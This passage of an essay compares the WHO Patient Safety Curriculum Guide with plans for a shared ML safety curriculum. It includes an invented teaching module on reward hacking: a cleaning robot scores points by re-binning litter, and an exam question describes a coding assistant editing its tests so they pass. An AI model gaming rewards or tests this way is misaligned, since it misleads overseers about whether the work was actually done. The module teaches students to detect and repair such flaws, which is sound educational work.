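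The best-supported lesson from the Guide is that a written guide is not enough by itself. Teachers or administrators made this complaint in both trials and in North America, Pakistan and Kenya. It is less certain how much training teachers need. In the Australian course that had lasting effects on attitudes, the small-group tutors had no earlier training in patient safety. A sensible plan would be to offer a short workshop with each unfamiliar module and test whether classes do better when their lecturer has attended the workshop.

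### Cases that teachers can replace

Teachers in both trials and in Jordan wanted to replace the Guide's cases with their own. Dental schools had the most trouble with the Guide, which had too few cases suited to them. No study compared classes that used local cases with classes that used the Guide's, so it is unknown whether students learn more from local cases.

In computing, the branch of the subject may matter more than the country. Robotics lecturers in Nairobi and Lyon can probably use the same case, but their students may find a case about a chatbot irrelevant. A curriculum written mainly around chatbots could fit robotics or medical imaging as badly as the hospital cases fitted dentistry.

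Embedded EthiCS deals with this by giving each course its own question. In 2025, students in a course on planning methods discussed an accident in San Francisco where a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car. The car then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. The students had to consider how to design and train a system for situations that nobody had predicted.

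A shared ML curriculum should include at least two cases per topic, from different branches of the field, and a page on how to write more. Its writers could also ask lecturers in several branches to try the material before publication, since the Guide's shortage of dental cases became obvious only when schools started teaching from it.

### Permission to adapt and translate

The WHO wanted schools to adapt the Guide, but its contradictory rules about permission made this harder than necessary. Translators always had to ask for permission first.

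Money may have been as large an obstacle as permission in the seven-year wait for a German edition. Other translations appeared sooner under the same rules, and a foundation had to pay for the German one. Translating the Atlas also depends on money. Its team's funding appeal, Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, makes Mandarin the first priority for translation, but includes a Chinese version only if the project raises at least €134,000 for the year. The next level, €183,000, adds another four professional translations.

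Open licences are therefore worth having because they are easy to apply and remove one obstacle, but there is little evidence that they increase use by themselves. The choice of licence matters to anyone who wants to combine materials. The University of Toronto's *Modules* page invites lecturers to adapt its ethics modules for non-commercial use, provided they share the result under the same licence. A lecturer could not merge one of those modules with a rewritten chapter of the CAIS textbook and publish the result, because the textbook's licence does not allow it.

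A shared curriculum would do best with one licence for everything, printed in the same words on the website and in the files. From the start, the licence should let people translate the material and change the cases. The curriculum should also include its own short text on each topic, because a list of links would leave every translator to negotiate with the owners of the readings. Open Casebook hosts a course on AI safety and law that partly does this. The course was put on that platform so that instructors could alter the content, and some are expected to skip sections.

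### Shared tests

Students in the WHO's two trials and the Jordanian study answered many of the same questions, which makes the results easier to compare. Any new curriculum should likewise supply a questionnaire with its slides.

Most of the evaluation questions asked for students' opinions, and the second trial's knowledge test was too hard to show much of what they had learned. Early evaluations in ML safety have repeated some of these weaknesses. Tan and colleagues taught a seven-week course to 35 students at a Japanese university and received 19 questionnaires at the end. Sixteen of the 19 respondents said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims on ethics and safety, but no one had surveyed them before the course.

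The Aberdeen team could only ask about intentions. Computing lecturers could do much better, because they can observe their students' work more easily than medical teachers can. They can hand out a program with a hidden safety fault and count how many students report it. Two universities can use the same program, and a class that has not yet had the module can serve as the comparison.

This would still not show what graduates do at work, where a manager may want the product shipped. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's large introductory course, told the Harvard Gazette that graduates often do not feel able to question what their company asks them to do. Medical students in the first trial were similarly pessimistic about admitting errors, and a class did little to change that.

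The lack of shared, properly tested questions weakened nearly every study of the Guide, so the case for developing them is strong. A curriculum team should try the questions on a few classes first and drop any that almost everyone gets right before the teaching or wrong after it.

### An illustration: one session on reward hacking

The following invented module shows how these choices might look in practice. It is for a course on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn it points. The module covers reward hacking, which happens when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The session lasts 90 minutes, the upper end of what the Guide allows for a topic, and its parts follow the order of a topic in Part B.

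**Outcomes.** Students should know that a reward is only a measure of a goal, and that an agent can increase the reward without achieving the goal. They should be able to find such a flaw in a given reward, propose a fix and check the fix for new flaws.

**Case.** A cleaning robot has 100 steps to clear five pieces of litter from a room. The programmer gives it one point each time a piece goes into the bin. Fetching a piece from the floor and binning it takes four steps. The robot can also take a piece out of the bin in one step and put it back in another.

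A robot that cleans the room and stops earns 5 points in 20 steps. A robot that bins one piece and then uses the other 96 steps to take it out and put it back repeatedly earns 1 + 96 ÷ 2 = 49 points, and leaves four pieces on the floor. Cleaning the whole room first and then taking a piece out and putting it back for the remaining steps earns only 5 + 80 ÷ 2 = 45 points. An agent that learns to collect as many points as possible will therefore leave the room dirty.

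**Exercise.** Groups of four look for the highest-scoring behaviour before the lecturer reveals it, and then repair the reward. One good repair is to subtract a point whenever a piece comes out of the bin. If *n*ₜ is the number of pieces in the bin after step *t*, the robot now earns *n*ₜ − *n*ₜ₋₁ at each step. Over the whole 100 steps this adds up to

(*n*₁ − *n*₀) + (*n*₂ − *n*₁) + … + (*n*₁₀₀ − *n*₉₉) = *n*₁₀₀ − *n*₀

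because everything in between cancels. Only the contents of the bin at the end count, so taking litter out and putting it back earns nothing.

The lecturer then mentions that there are three pens on a desk, that putting each one in the bin takes four steps, and that the bin's sensor cannot distinguish a pen from litter.

| What the robot does | Points, first reward | Points, repaired reward | Litter left on the floor |
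|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room and stops | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cleans the room, then takes one piece out and puts it back | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Bins one piece, then takes it out and puts it back | 49 | 1 | 4 |
| Cleans the room, then bins the pens | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Under the repaired reward, the robot that scores highest throws away the pens. Each group writes one more repair and passes it to another group, which tries to exploit it.

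In the last 15 minutes, students discuss how the programmer could have missed the problem. Anyone who looked only at the score of 49 would have thought the run had gone very well. Students list what else to record, such as a photograph of the floor after each run, and who should look at it. The systems approach carries over quite well here, because the failure required a poor reward, a crude sensor and a report that shows only the score, all at once.

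**Assessment.** The written exam has a ten-minute question about a different system. A company rewards a coding assistant for every test its program passes, and the assistant can edit the tests. Students name a way the assistant could score well without doing the job, a check that would reveal it, a repair, and a weakness that would remain after the repair. The next programming assignment also contains a reward with a loophole. The lecturer does not mention the loophole, and students get marks for reporting it. This serves the same purpose as the drug chart with a prescribing error on it. Because AI tools can write the code for them, students also spend five minutes explaining their results to a teaching assistant.

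**Teacher notes.**

- Students need to know what a reward is and how an agent learns from one. A lecturer in reinforcement learning already knows the mathematics and should need only an hour or two to prepare.
- Some students will call the robot lazy or dishonest. Ask them which line of the program they would change.
- Others will suggest longer training. In this case longer training is likely to make the robot better at playing with the bin.
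- The Guide's terms "slip", "lapse" and "violation" do not apply to the robot, because they depend on what a person meant to do. They do apply to the programmer.
- Replace the robot with a case from your own field, such as a video service that rewards its recommendations for clicks.
- A separate sheet gives two recent examples from AI developers' published reports, with the date when someone last checked them.

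A lecturer could easily find background reading. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the reading group of a student organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already covers reward misspecification and specification gaming, two names for much the same problem. The Atlas also covers misspecification. The lecturer would still have to give up an existing class to make room, but that should be easier here than in most courses because choosing a reward is already part of the subject, just as infection control was already part of microbiology.

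### Who would bring the departments together

The WHO has member states, and their health ministries respond when it writes to them. No organisation has a similar relationship with computer science departments. The closest is probably the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose task forces publish guidelines for computer science degrees about once a decade. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) found no documented case of a university applying those guidelines to its whole curriculum.

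The 2023 guidelines give AI 12 of the 270 core hours in a degree, and those hours have to cover topics including search, machine learning and the effects of AI on society. Eleven safety topics at an hour each would use up nearly all of them, so some sessions would have to go into optional courses or into degrees in AI, which also vary widely. Among the 66 American AI majors that Muzny and colleagues analysed, compulsory AI courses made up between 3 and 42 of about 120 credits. More than a third of the majors required a course on the ethics of AI.

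Governments also have less influence over computing degrees than over medical ones, because most programmers do not need a licence to work. Doctors and nurses do, so a regulator can in principle insist that they learn patient safety.

This difference is real, but the WHO's position achieved less than it might seem. The WHO could not require universities to use the Guide either, and the trials in Jordan and Saudi Arabia did not lead to national teaching in either country. It did provide a respected name, a way to find volunteers in every region and money for evaluation. A group of well-known universities could supply some of that. Harvard, for example, has helped nine members of an alliance of Hispanic-serving institutions to pilot AI ethics programmes, with funding from the National Science Foundation.

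A group of elite universities might, however, produce material that best suits universities like them. Harvard's AI safety course had 274 expressions of interest for about 70 places. Its staff selected students through an entry assignment and reimbursed each group up to about $500 for final project costs. A department with two hundred students and no such budget needs exercises that run on paper or an ordinary laptop, like the cleaning robot exercise.

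### What experts disagree about

When the Guide came out, people working in patient safety disagreed about some things but agreed on the field's basic ideas. All five frameworks that Eloranta and colleagues compared share these ideas.

AI experts disagree more. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the second statement was 1.57 among safety researchers and 3.57 among people in industry. Field found two clusters of belief. Experts in one see AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The group averages are rough, because only about ten safety researchers took part and most came from a single fellowship,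 but the split is familiar from the wider debate.

The disagreement makes a curriculum's compulsory topic hard to write. Many lecturers will refuse to teach it if it opens with human extinction, and most safety researchers will think it has missed the point if it leaves out catastrophic risk altogether. People may also distrust whoever teaches it. A reader of the post about Harvard's course worried that its closeness to OpenAI might lead teachers to dismiss concerns about self-improving AI, although another reader thought such ties acceptable if the lecturer was open about the controversy.

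Existing textbooks also differ in emphasis. According to the Atlas's team, the CAIS book devotes much of its space to safety engineering and complex systems and covers evaluation, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection, while the Atlas gives each a chapter.

A modular design can handle much of this. Both of Field's camps can accept that systems exploit badly chosen rewards, since anyone can watch the cleaning robot do it. The compulsory session could consist of failures that students can reproduce, and an optional topic could cover forecasts about future systems and present the arguments on each side. Some students at Harvard had asked for more encouragement to question contested claims. But lecturers who doubt catastrophic risk will skip the optional topic, and according to Field's results, they also know the least about the arguments.

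### How quickly the material ages

The WHO has not revised the Guide since 2011, and most of it is still usable. An ML safety course of the same age would now be of only historical interest. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an AI system has to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments operate. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. A slide that uses this result to show what AI cannot do has to include the date of the result, because each new model can change the score.

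A shared curriculum could keep stable ideas separate from examples that will go out of date. The definition of reward hacking and the arithmetic of the cleaning robot don't depend on which model is newest. The Swiss cheese model has been used in patient safety for decades and is now used in ML safety too. If the text of each topic contains only stable ideas like these, and everything about current systems goes on a separate sheet marked with its date, a lecturer can see at once what needs checking.

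This works less well for some topics. A unit on how to monitor AI systems has to teach methods, and a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, so the whole text would need an expiry date. The writers may also not know in advance which ideas are stable, so they should expect to move some material from the text to the sheet.

Somebody also has to do the checking. The Atlas's team, which had one full-time member, wrote in its funding appeal that keeping up with new research had become increasingly difficult. It estimated that a proper update would take at least 20 hours per section. The book has nine chapters of three to five sections each, so updating all of it would take at least 540 to 900 hours, or between three and six months of one person's full-time work. The team has started to use AI to search and summarise the literature, which should reduce the time needed,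 but a person still has to decide what belongs in a course. When nobody has that job, a course can go without updates, as the repository for the CAIS course has for almost two years.

One editor might be able to review a shared curriculum of eleven topics every year if the dated sheets were short. Before the first edition comes out, the curriculum's founders would need to decide who will pay the editor in the third year, when the launch grant has run out but the slides don't yet look out of date.
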